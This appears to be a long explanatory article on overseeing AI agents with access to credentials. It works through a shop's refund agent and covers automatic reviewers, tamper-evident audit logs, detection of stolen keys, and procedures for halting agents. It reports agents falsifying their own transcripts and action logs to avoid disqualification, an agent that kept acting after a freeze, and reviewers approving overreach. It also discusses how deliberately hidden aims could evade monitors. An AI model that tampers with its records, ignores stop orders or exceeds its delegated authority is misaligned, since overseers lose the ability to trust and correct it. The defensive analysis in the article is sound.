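Auto mode's classifier is itself a Claude model, and Codex's agent and reviewer both come from OpenAI. If similar training gave an agent and its reviewer the same misconception, the reviewer would tend to approve the mistaken calls that result.

Anthropic's own analysis partly supports this objection. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had already made the same mistake. The 17% miss rate also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because the real examples came from calls that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later.

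The case for automatic review is that a reviewer can have a different task and different evidence from the agent, even when their underlying models are similar. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overreach when it received the agent's explanations and tool results. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a reviewer that read only the command allowed harm in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and adding a report of the command's effects cut this to 1.0%. Many of a reviewer's apparent blind spots may therefore result from missing information.

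People don't necessarily catch the dangerous commands that auto mode misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so having them check whatever auto mode allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses. A developer who reads a few important calls carefully should do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

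Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review isn't designed to handle an agent that deliberately hides its aims, because such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on reviewing code, treats automatic review as one of several checks, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and its internal activity.

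### When a thief makes the calls

If a thief signs in to the harness with Dana's password and tells the agent to refund 60 orders, the agent's calls still go through the enforcement point, so the $800 limit applies. An automatic reviewer can also block actions that no user may authorise. In auto mode, these include sending secrets outside the company, and organisations can add others.

The rest of the review works less well against the thief, because it depends on what the user asked for, and his messages appear to come from the user. If the agent had decided by itself to refund 60 orders, the reviewer might have called it overreach, but when the thief requests the refunds, his request looks like the user's consent. He would also receive the approval prompts, unless the shop sends them to Dana's phone.

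A thief who calls the provider directly with a copied payment key avoids both the review and the harness's refund policy. If the shop has moved that key to a separate refund service, the service can also hold large refunds until Dana approves them with her own login. A thief with only the harness's credential would then need her approval for large refunds too. If he has the payment key itself, the provider may still notice an unfamiliar caller.

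## Audit logs that separate user, agent and thief

A call that a thief sends straight to the payment provider never reaches the shop's enforcement point, so the provider's log may be the only record of it. Suppose that log contains just the time, the request, the key and the result. These are the lines for the cracked kettle if Dana pays the refund by hand from a support page, if the agent pays it, and if a thief does so with a copy of the agent's key:

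```
10:04:12  POST /refunds  order=4417  amount=38.00  key=shop-live  200
10:04:31  POST /refunds  order=4417  amount=38.00  key=shop-live  200
10:04:50  POST /refunds  order=4417  amount=38.00  key=shop-live  200
```

The log lines differ only in the seconds of their timestamps, because the support page, the agent and the thief all use the same payment key. A manager who finds 60 such lines can't tell whether to replace the key, correct the agent or talk to Dana.

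### Nine fields

The provider can record only what it receives. The shop can record more if it has moved the payment key to its own refund service, where Dana signs in herself and the agent presents a token that identifies both of them. Suppose the token is tied to a private key and the thief has copied only the token.

| Field | Dana | The agent | The thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Dana | Dana | Dana |
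| Agent identity | None | refund-agent | refund-agent |
| Delegation | None | Dana to refund-agent | Dana to refund-agent |
| Token identifier | t-310 | t-522 | t-522 |
| Key binding | Key on Dana's laptop | Harness's key | No valid proof |
| Source | Shop's office | Harness's server | Unfamiliar address |
| Task identifier | Ticket 9107 | Ticket 9107 | Missing or invented |
| Model and policy versions | Policy 14 | Model's name, policy 14 | No model or an invented one, policy 14 |
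| Decision | Allowed, $500 limit | Allowed, $100 limit | Refused, no valid proof |

The first three fields separate Dana from the agent but not the agent from the thief, because the copied token contains the same names, including the actor's. The fields still matter, because Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

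The token identifier links all the calls made with one token, so once the shop knows that a thief made one of them, it can list the others. The log should contain an identifier or a hash, never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use any bearer token stored in it.

If the agent had used a bearer token, the key-binding field would have been empty and the service would have allowed the thief's refund. The source address would then have been the best remaining clue, unless the thief was working from inside the shop's network.

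The version fields help most when the agent is at fault. If wrong refunds began on the day the shop changed models, the manager can start by checking the model change. The policy version shows which rules applied at the time, even if they have since changed.

The service should record each decision, whether an approval or a refusal, and the rule it applied. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also lists an approval identifier and an execution count among the fields for an action. With both fields, the shop could find an agent that had used one approval from Dana to pay two refunds.

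How much an investigator can trust a field depends on who filled it in. The refund service sees the source address and checks the proof itself, and the authorization server signs the names. The caller supplies the task and the model, so a thief can copy or invent them. The service can at least check that ticket 9107 exists, is open and came from the customer who placed order 4417.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar problem with the marks it uses to distinguish agents' calls from people's. AWS's own MCP servers add a mark to every call they pass on, and callers can't forge it. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add a mark itself, so an intruder who changes the server's code can change the mark. Neither mark appears when an agent calls AWS from a command line instead of through MCP, so an unmarked call may have come from an agent.

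### The agent trace and the API log

The harness records the ticket, the model's output, and each tool call and its result in an agent trace. The service that receives a request keeps an API log. The trace can show why the agent asked for a refund, and the API log shows which requests arrived, including any that didn't come from the agent.

To join the two, the harness makes up an identifier for each task and sends it with every request. Model Context Protocol has a convention for this, so that different companies' software uses the same field name and format. The shop sends refund requests without MCP, so its harness would put the identifier in an ordinary web header:

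```
traceparent: 00-8c1f0e5a7d2b4963a1f4c87e05bd3926-5e7a19c04bd2f836-01
```

The longer number identifies the whole task and the shorter one identifies a step within it. If the payment provider doesn't record this header but returns its own request number, the harness can save that number in the trace instead.

The manager can then take each of the 60 refunds in the provider's log and look for the tool call that produced it.

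| API log | Agent trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | No matching tool call | Someone else used the key |
| Refund | Matching call that fits the ticket | Ordinary work |
| Refund | Matching call that doesn't fit the ticket | The agent made a mistake, overreached or followed an outsider's text |
| No refund | Tool call with a result | The log is incomplete or the trace is false |

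If none of the 60 refunds has a matching tool call in the trace, the shop should replace the key first. If all of them match and the trace begins with a ticket about a new policy on March orders, a new key won't help. The trace needs to include the ticket's text so that the shop can tell whether the ticket steered the agent or the agent overstepped on its own.

### When the match misleads

A trace can be missing without a theft. Some harnesses save money by recording only a sample of their runs. If the shop kept one trace in ten, nine out of ten legitimate refunds would look like thefts. The harness can also crash between sending a request and writing the trace. Another program, such as the accounting script, may use the same key. An agent that can run commands may also send a request from a script. The trace then contains the command, but the request carries no identifier.

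The test can fail across companies, as with the café's key. The courier's log contains a cancellation made with that key, but the café has no matching trace because the trace is on the kettle shop's server. The café would suspect a thief and replace the key, but nobody would learn that an agent was involved unless the kettle shop searched its own traces.

A matching trace doesn't rule out a thief either. A thief who controls the harness, or signs in to it as Dana, makes calls with genuine traces. Someone who finds an old request in a log can copy its identifier, so the shop should also check that the order, amount and time match.

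Some legitimate calls seem not to fit their task. For example, Dana might have promised a customer a refund by phone and then told the agent to pay it on a ticket about something else. Other calls fit their task but are still wrong, such as a refund for an intact kettle that the customer described as cracked.

The records are hard to join without a shared identifier. AWS warns that the lines in its log files don't appear in any specific order, and that the tool names in them may differ from those in the agent's software.

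### Hash chains

Someone who breaks into the shop may want to edit the log as well. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The hash stored with each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), entry(i))
```

H is normally the SHA-256 function, but simple arithmetic can show how a chain works. Suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

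| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 7 × 500 + 38 = 3,538 | 538 |
| 2 | $90 | 7 × 538 + 90 = 3,856 | 856 |
| 3 | $25 | 7 × 856 + 25 = 6,017 | 017 |

A thief changes the second refund from $90 to $9. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash now gets 775 instead of the stored 856. If the thief replaces 856 with 775, the third entry no longer matches, because its hash should now be 450. To hide the change, he has to recalculate the hash of the second entry and every entry after it.

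This toy function would be easy to fool, since a refund of $1,090 gives the same hash as one of $90. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash. The software must also write every entry in one fixed format, or two different entries could produce the same text and therefore the same hash. *KYA* (2026) describes an evidence log for agents that prevents this by marking each value's type. The paper credits chained audit logs to work published in 1997 and 1998.

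The program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks a chain of log entries by replaying it from a fixed starting word and reporting the first mismatch. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also reports whether the cause is a missing entry number, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry.

A thief who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash. In the example, he ends up with a valid chain whose last hash is 450. He could also delete the third entry, which leaves a valid chain of two. The shop would notice either change only if it had saved the original last hash, 017, where he couldn't alter it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that nobody can overwrite, or a public log that only accepts additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) periodically puts a commitment to the log on a blockchain. Entries written since the last saved hash remain unprotected,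 so a shop that saves one every hour could lose up to an hour's evidence.

*KYA* instead uses a secret key to calculate each hash. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't produce valid new hashes. The key then needs as much protection as the log.

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the harness wrote it or that the harness recorded everything that happened. If the harness never records a refund, the entries before and after it still link together normally. A thief's refund gets a valid hash like any other, and the chain doesn't show who made it.

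### Logs beyond the agent's reach

An agent may itself write false log entries. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The following month METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

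Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. A separate summary by Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents also changed some action logs they could reach. The transcripts didn't come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful edit of the transcripts' source.

The 7% figure is a poor guide to ordinary agents, because these were hacking agents and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The investigators may also have missed some cases, because they relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation is still good evidence that an agent may tamper with its records when it expects something to depend on them.

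The shop should therefore send its log entries to a separate service, using a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The agent also shouldn't have permission to switch off logging, as the log-searching agent in Merveille's account did.

Separate storage protects log entries only after they arrive. If an agent can run commands on the harness's machine, it may be able to falsify a tool's result before the harness records it. The refund service should therefore also log every request on its own server, so that the agent would have to falsify both records to hide a refund.

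An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either record. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Crane's agent could have written a plausible confession whatever had happened. Reasoning the model wrote before the call is more useful, and the METR investigators used it to study why agents had joined the attack. The shop should still check the API log to see whether the agent did what it had planned.

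### What current tools record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model the harness requested and the model that replied. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the record of a tool call, which includes the tool's name and an identifier for the call. That record has no dedicated field for the user, the delegation or the token, so the shop would have to add them.

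Under the conventions, recording the arguments and results of tool calls is optional, and software should not record instructions, messages and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that the agent called `issue_refund`, but not which order it refunded, how much it paid or the text of the ticket. The manager could match the 60 refunds to tool calls but would not know why the agent made them.

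These conventions may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a blog post from the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August. Support varies by product. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* reports that GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor exports full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and measurements, and Claude Code's traces are still in beta.

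Cloud audit logs record calls on the provider's side. An entry in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, contains the caller's identity and network address, the time and the request. For calls to AWS's MCP server, it also includes a session number and an exact copy of the request's parameters. MCP clients put the trace identifier in those parameters, so it should appear in the log. When an agent connects through OAuth, CloudTrail records the user's approval and each new token, and the entries for later calls refer to that sign-in. An investigator can follow a call back to the person who connected the agent, but the sample entry AWS publishes has no field for the model or the reason for the call.

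### Execution provenance

Even with both records, someone has to work out which input led to which call. Researchers call a map of these links execution provenance; it connects what an agent read, what it did and what resulted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. Suppose someone has planted a false note in the shop agent's memory saying that wholesale customers get automatic refunds. The note could cause a refund without justifying it. A trace that only lists what the agent read before it acted would show the note and the order record together, without distinguishing between them.

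*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording more than tool calls. When an agent saves a note, the harness would record which text the note came from, so that the shop could trace a false refund policy to a ticket from weeks earlier. When a long session no longer fits in the model's input, the harness shortens it and may drop an instruction such as "never refund gift cards". The harness would record which instructions it kept and dropped. Without that record, the shop would see a forbidden refund and assume that the model had ignored its instructions.

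Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents. They found no benchmark that tested the whole chain from source to action, and few reports of traces protected against tampering. A detailed reconstruction of an agent's run is of little use to an investigator if the agent could have edited the trace it was based on. The review may have missed some works, because Wang and colleagues chose them by following citations from 15 starting points and no second person independently checked their judgments. Many of the papers on monitoring and enforcement hadn't yet gone through peer review.

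### Storage and privacy

Making the log tamper-evident takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each chained entry. If the shop records four actions for each of its 200 daily tickets, storage comes to about 0.4 MB a day, or 150 MB a year.

The content takes more space because a harness resends much of the earlier text to the model at every step. If the full input averaged 50 kB for each of those 800 daily actions, the shop would store about 15 GB a year, which is still cheap. A company whose agents took ten million actions a day would store 500 GB daily.

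Privacy is a bigger problem for the shop. Full traces would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and anything they had pasted into a ticket, such as the café's key. A thief who reached the traces might get the customer data he wanted without breaking into the order system. OpenTelemetry recommends that busy live systems keep the content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the trace. The shop could then let Dana see which tools the agent had called without showing her every customer's messages. The shop should also remove any keys from the messages before saving them.

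Customers may ask the shop to delete their data, and deleting an entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each hash from a fingerprint of the content instead of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry, so the chain can still be verified. But if the fingerprint is an ordinary hash of something short, such as a phone number, anyone with the log can recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches.

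### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore meet the logging duty with a file that an intruder could edit unnoticed. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

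The duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

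A refund agent for a kettle shop is probably not high-risk, so the shop can mostly choose how long to keep its logs, within the limits of data protection law. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate the 60 overnight refunds, but not to show that one customer had reported nine cracked kettles in nine months.

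## Detecting a stolen credential in use

Logs help the shop explain 60 unusual refunds after a manager notices them. To catch a thief who is still using the key, software has to check calls as they arrive and alert someone when they look wrong. Most alerts depend on a baseline, a record of how the credential's rightful holder normally behaves. A baseline works well for the script that refunds returned parcels, because the script makes the same few requests every day. An agent's calls vary with its tasks, so a thief's calls are easier to mistake for the agent's own.

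### Addresses, devices and failed proofs

The payment provider records the network address each request comes from and usually the name of the software that sent it. A simple baseline lists the addresses and programs that have used the key in the past month. The shop's list has one address, so a request from any other address should trigger an alert.

Many agents connect from more places. A cloud platform may start extra copies of a harness on new servers when the workload grows, each with a new address. A developer's coding agent may run on her laptop in Leeds and in a data centre in Virginia within the same minute. If a person signed in from both places that quickly, it would set off an "impossible travel" alert, which is triggered when nobody could have made the journey between two sign-ins in the time available.

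Even so, a leaked key can be used from such a mixture of addresses that it stands out. *No single pane of glass* (Graslie, 2026) describes a stolen secret for a service principal, Microsoft's name for an account that a program signs in with. Over about two weeks, requests with the secret came from commercial VPNs, the anonymity network Tor and small hosting companies in the US, Europe and Hong Kong. Most of the callers only looked around, and Graslie concludes that several unconnected people or programs had the secret. Then one caller took the directory's top administrator role about two and a half minutes after signing in. An alert on unfamiliar addresses could have warned the owner days earlier. Graslie works for Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

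With sender-constrained tokens, an API can detect theft without a baseline. If a thief presents the shop's token with a proof signed by his own key, the API refuses the request and logs the failure, so the shop can learn of the theft before it loses any money. Failures can also have innocent causes. A harness with a slow clock signs proofs that look too old, and one that resends a request may reuse a proof the API has already received. Agents retry often, so they can produce these errors in bursts. A proof signed by the wrong key is rarer, but it can occur without theft if the harness creates a new key when it restarts and keeps using an old token.

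### Hours, endpoints and volume

Dana signs in between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays, so a call under her name at 3 a.m. is unusual. But the shop's agent works all night, so a thief can use its key at any hour without the timing standing out.

An endpoint is an address within an API for one kind of request, such as `/refunds`. A service can list the endpoints each credential has used and raise an alert at the first call to a new one. This works well for the payment key, which has only been used for refunds, but badly for a coding agent, because each new task may need an endpoint the agent has never called.

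For volume, the shop can count refunds and set a limit from past counts. Suppose the agent pays an average of nine refunds a day. If customers' problems arise independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The shop might set its limit two standard deviations above the average:

```
daily limit:   9 + 2 × √9    = 15
weekly limit:  63 + 2 × √63  ≈ 79
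```

In normal trading, the agent would exceed the daily limit of 15 refunds about one day in 45. A thief who takes one refund a minute exceeds it within 16 minutes, but a patient thief who takes three a day, worth $114 in total, exceeds it on only about one day in eight. The shop should also use the weekly limit, which catches the patient thief more often because his 21 extra refunds take the week's total past 79 in about seven weeks out of ten.

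Refunds don't always arrive independently. If a pallet of kettles falls off a lorry and 40 customers report broken ones on the same day, their legitimate refunds set off the daily alert. The shop can reduce these false alarms by comparing refunds with tickets, so that 40 refunds look suspicious when there are no tickets to explain them. An agent's workload is usually a better guide to how many calls it should make than the number it made on the same day last week.

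Sometimes only the provider can see how many times an attacker has signed in. Tom's Hardware reported that in the ConnectWise attack, which used ARTEX, the intruders used four stolen application credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. They spread the sign-ins across many customers' accounts, so each customer may have seen only one or two.

### New login methods

A thief who expects a stolen password to stop working may add his own way to sign in, such as his phone number or authenticator app. For a program's account, he adds a new secret or certificate. The identity service records the account's login methods before and after the change. People replace their phones only every few years, so additions are rare enough for a company to check almost every one with the account's owner.

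A company that creates dozens of agents and replaces their secrets automatically may log hundreds of credential additions a week, but it can still check who made each one. If the company's deployment software normally adds the agents' credentials, an addition by any other account deserves an alert. In the case Graslie describes, the attacker added secrets to 26 applications in about 20 minutes. A single addition can matter as much on an Entra blueprint, because one new credential there gives access to every agent made from the blueprint, as Datadog Security Labs showed.

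### Decoy keys

A decoy key looks like a real credential, but nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The shop could create a second payment key that permits nothing, save it in a file called `payment-backup` on the harness's server, and ask the provider to report any request that carries it. Normally there would be no such requests, whatever the agent's hours, addresses or workload.

A decoy key can trigger an alert quickly. The machines that hrbrmstr observed tried the decoys they had stolen within seconds. But a decoy triggers no alert if the thief copies only the real key, and a careful thief may avoid a key that looks too convenient. SANS, which trains security staff, covers decoys for agents alongside short-lived, sender-constrained tokens.

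An agent can also set off the alert when nothing has been stolen. If a developer asks an agent to tidy up old keys, the agent might test the decoy in good faith. Crane's agent might have tried a decoy if it had found one before the real token. The shop would want to know about either case.

Decoys can also be data, such as an invented customer that the shop adds to its order system. No ticket will ever concern her, so anyone who looks up her order is probably browsing or copying the whole database. This can catch both a thief and an agent that reads more than its task requires.

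### The METR theft

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal Amazon cloud server and had deliberately put a dashboard for them on the public web, behind a Google login. According to METR (2026), the dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system had written most of it, and a flaw in the code disabled the login without warning. Anyone on the internet could use the dashboard for several days.

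METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of new web certificates for site names that suggested language models or agents. The server held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer, which gave access only to public models. The attacker asked an agent for the key, got it, and added an SSH key to keep access to the server. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this figure is the credits' commercial value, not METR's loss, because the developer had given METR the credits.

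METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its evaluations use models heavily, and its staff had grown used to strange errors, including many false reports that they had exceeded a usage limit.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show every user the data on requests refused for exceeding such limits.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget ran out, and it had no way to put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

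The address, hour and volume alerts described above would all have been hard to set for this key. METR found the theft when it recognised that no evaluation accounted for the rise in use, in effect by comparing the key's calls with the work being done.

METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can, and it monitors keys for unusual use. It logs more API activity and has tried to remove alerts that were mostly noise. It tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on outside machines, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. In May a group of attackers used agents to probe METR's public systems. METR learned of this from a tip-off.

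### Spending caps as alarms

The METR thief's average daily use was:

```
$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day
```

A cap limits all spending on a key, including the rightful holder's. METR doesn't say how much its researchers normally spent, so suppose it was $10,000 a day.

| Daily cap on the key | Most the thief can use in 21 days without blocking METR's work | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | Nothing |
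| $30,000 | $420,000 | $180,000 |
| $15,000 | $105,000 | $495,000 |

If the thief took more than that, the researchers' own requests would start to fail and someone might investigate. But METR's staff might have dismissed the failures as more of the false errors they were used to. The cap should therefore trigger a message that names the key. If someone cancelled the key on the day of the first message, a $15,000 cap would limit the thief to less than $15,000, so the message could save more than the cap alone.

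Spending on the shop's key to its model provider is much easier to cap. If the agent normally spends $12 a day, a $40 daily cap leaves room for a busy day, and a thief spending at the METR rate would reach it in about two minutes. A spending cap can't protect the helpdesk token, because reading a ticket costs nothing.

### False alarms in a million calls

Suppose the credentials of a company's agents and programs are used for a million API calls a day, 100 of them by thieves. The company's detector flags 99% of the thieves' calls and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

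```
true alerts:         100 × 99%       = 99
false alerts:        999,900 × 0.1%  ≈ 1,000
share that is real:  99 ÷ 1,099      ≈ 9%
```

Ten of every eleven alerts are false because legitimate calls far outnumber those made with stolen credentials. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 23 people working eight-hour days. The shop, with about 800 calls a day, would get fewer than one false alarm a day from the same detector.

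Counting alerts for each key helps. Suppose the million calls come from 5,000 keys, and the thieves use one of them. That key sets off 99 alerts, while the others average 0.2 each. If the company investigates only keys with at least five alerts in a day, and the false alarms are spread randomly across the keys, it will investigate an innocent key about once every three months.

False alarms often come in groups, though. When a harness moves to a new server, every call it makes may look suspicious until the baseline adjusts. The method also fails against a thief who needs only one call, such as a request that exports the customer list, because that call sets off only one alert among a thousand.

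The company could also wait for two different signals, such as a new address and a new endpoint. If both had the error rates above and were independent, they would flag 98 malicious calls and only about one legitimate call a day. But they aren't independent, because a developer who sets up a new agent changes both at once.

### Sequences that gave intruders away

Since May 2026, Microsoft has tracked intruders who phone employees, pose as the IT helpdesk and send them to a fake login page. They often claim the employee must update a passkey, which replaces a password with a private key on the employee's device. Microsoft reconstructed one of the intrusions minute by minute.

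| Minute | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Signed in from a device the company didn't manage |
| 1 | Passed the second login check |
| 2 | Listed the applications the employee could use |
| 4 | Opened the employee's sign-in and security information |
| 11–50 | Requested document sites and the mailbox |
| 14 | Signed in to a portal for internal applications and desktops |

Microsoft says that abuse of Graph, its API for company data in Microsoft 365, rarely looks suspicious in a single call. Intruders in the campaign typically added their own login method, mapped the company's users, permissions and files, and then copied documents and email. An employee might do any one of these things, so the order and variety of calls are more revealing. In one record, the new login method appears less than three minutes after the employee's authenticator app last approved a sign-in, which the intruder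 had presumably prompted.

The intruders took fewer than 1,000 files or emails in any hour and kept going for hours or days. They also often used separate addresses for signing in, searching and copying.

Microsoft published searches that companies can run on their logs. One flags an account that makes at least ten successful Graph requests from one address within 30 minutes, if the requests cover at least six paths and three kinds of information, such as users, files and mail. A legitimate agent could easily trigger this search. If a manager asks an agent to find everything about a contract and everyone working on it, the agent may search users, files and mail within a minute.

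Another search looks for broad exploration followed by copying within the same hour. It groups calls by address, so it would miss an intruder who changed address between the two stages. Grouping by account would catch that intruder but mix their calls with the employee's.

Microsoft also investigated Storm-2949, its name for a group that persuaded employees to approve login prompts during a password reset. The group removed the employees' login methods and registered its own. It used a script to search the company's directory for people with powerful roles, then tried to add a credential to a service principal but lacked permission.

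Later, the group changed the access settings of a store of secrets and read dozens of them, all within four minutes. It also changed a database's firewall to let itself in, copied data and then deleted the new firewall rules. Administrators change access settings and read secrets, but they seldom do both within minutes and then remove the evidence. One of the alerts Microsoft lists for this attack detects a policy change combined with a request for secrets. Microsoft says its security product helped analysts reconstruct the attack, but the group still copied data for several days.

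In a third case, an attacker that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 used two service principals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that one made more than 300 discovery requests over 15.5 hours, about one every three minutes. The other made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes and used several tokens at overlapping times, which Microsoft took as a sign of automation.

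Some signs of the attack appeared just before the deletions. According to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*, the second account listed the virtual machines and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds. It then requested the keys of a storage account that didn't exist, and the deletions began immediately after that request failed. A script written for the company's own cloud would rarely request a missing account, but an agent might, because models sometimes invent names. An agent with several sub-agents may also use overlapping tokens.

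A rule that triggers only after many deletions can be too slow for such an attack. Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Deletions by User* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and checks for one account deleting several storage accounts. At about 14 attempts a minute, Storm-3168 could make 70 more before the next check. A rule like the one in Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Deletion by Unusual User* can trigger on a single deletion, but it wouldn't help if the stolen account belonged to an agent that regularly deletes test storage.

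These searches also need records that companies may not have. Graslie notes that Azure logs requests for a storage account's key, but logs later use of the key only if the company turns on extra logging. In the Sysdig case, the log of Graph calls started partway through the attack and didn't record the intruder becoming an administrator.

### When the rightful agent makes the calls

The shop's agent can wrongly refund intact kettles even when no credential has been stolen. Its requests still go to the usual endpoint from the usual server with the usual key. Requests from a thief who controls that server can look the same.

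| Signal | Thief on his own computer | Thief on the harness's server | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address or device | Yes | No | No |
| Failed key binding | Yes, if he lacks the private key | No | No |
| Unusual hours | No, because the agent works all night | No | No |
| New endpoint | If he explores | If he explores | If it leaves its usual work |
| Sudden volume | If he hurries | If he hurries | If it repeats a mistake |
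| Spending above a cap | If he spends enough | If he spends enough | If it spends enough |
| Added login method | If he adds one | If he adds one | Only if it can and does add one |
| Decoy | If he tries it | If he tries it | If it looks for other keys or data |

Alerts on volume, spending and decoys still work because they don't depend on who is calling. If one of METR's own agents had got stuck in a loop and used $28,600 of credits a day, a spending alert would have gone off just as it would for the thief. The alert wouldn't have identified the cause, so METR would still have had to compare the key's use with its agents' traces.

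None of the signals catches a single refund for an intact kettle. The PocketOS deletion was also a single request, but a rule that flagged the token's first attempt to delete a volume would have caught it. However, nobody could have responded to the alert within the nine seconds that Crane reports.

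## Stopping a breach once it has begun

When a refund alert goes off, the shop's manager may not know whether a thief or the agent is issuing the refunds. She can stop both immediately by cancelling the payment key and pausing the agent. The steps she has to take before the shop pays refunds again depend on who made the calls.

### Shutting out a thief

Once the shop cancels a stolen payment key, the provider refuses the thief's next request. But if he took control of the harness's server, he could have copied all five of the agent's credentials, so the shop also has to replace the ones he hasn't used.

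The shop also has to end the thief's sessions, the periods in which a service treats a caller as already signed in. If he signed in with Dana's password, changing it keeps him from signing in again, but on some services he stays signed in on his own computer. Dana should therefore also use the setting that signs her account out everywhere.

The thief may have set up his own ways to get back in. The METR thief added an SSH key to the server, and the intruders Microsoft tracked registered their own login methods. The shop can compare its accounts, login methods, secrets and connected applications with a list from before the theft, and remove any that nobody can explain.

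If the manager puts a new payment key on a server the thief still controls, he can copy that one too. She should cancel the old key at once but install the new one only on a rebuilt server. Until then, Dana can pay refunds by hand on the provider's website.

### Halting an agent

A new key wouldn't stop the shop's own agent, because the harness would load it and carry on. The shop has to do four things instead:

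1. Halt every run of the agent.
2. Withdraw the authority that people delegated to it.
3. Undo what it did.
4. Restart it only after removing the cause.

Telling the model to stop isn't reliable, because it may keep acting anyway, as Lemkin's agent did after he declared a freeze. The shop has to stop the harness, along with any sub-agents, scheduled runs and queued calls. A single setting at the policy enforcement point that refuses all the agent's calls also helps, because it blocks copies of the agent that nobody remembered.

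If the harness halts after paying a refund but before recording it, the restarted agent could pay the same refund again. Many payment APIs let the caller prevent this by attaching an idempotency key, an identifier that makes the provider treat a repeated request as the original one.

The shop withdraws the delegation by disabling the agent's identity at the authorization server and revoking its refresh tokens. Otherwise, a forgotten copy of the harness could obtain new access tokens.

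The manager should use the API log to list what the agent did, since the agent's own account may be wrong. Suppose it paid 60 refunds of $38, a total of $2,280. If 20 are still pending and the provider can cancel them, the shop saves $760. The shop has to ask the other 40 customers to pay again, and some won't. It can't take back replies the agent sent, but it can send corrections. If the agent saved a false refund policy in its notes, the shop has to delete that policy too, or the agent may follow it after the restart.

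If a stranger's ticket caused the refunds, the shop can replay the ticket on a copy of the agent connected to a fake payment service. One harmless run isn't enough to show that the ticket is now safe, because the model can respond differently each time. If the ticket still triggers a refund one time in ten, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent replays will trigger one. The shop could then let the agent only look up orders for a few days before allowing it to pay refunds again.

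### How long a revoked token keeps working

An authorization server can revoke a token immediately, but an API may keep accepting it. How long it does so depends on how the API checks the token.

A self-contained access token carries everything the API needs to validate it, including the expiry time and the authorization server's signature. The API checks these without contacting the server, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires. Revoking the refresh token stops it from being used to get new access tokens, but those already issued may still work.

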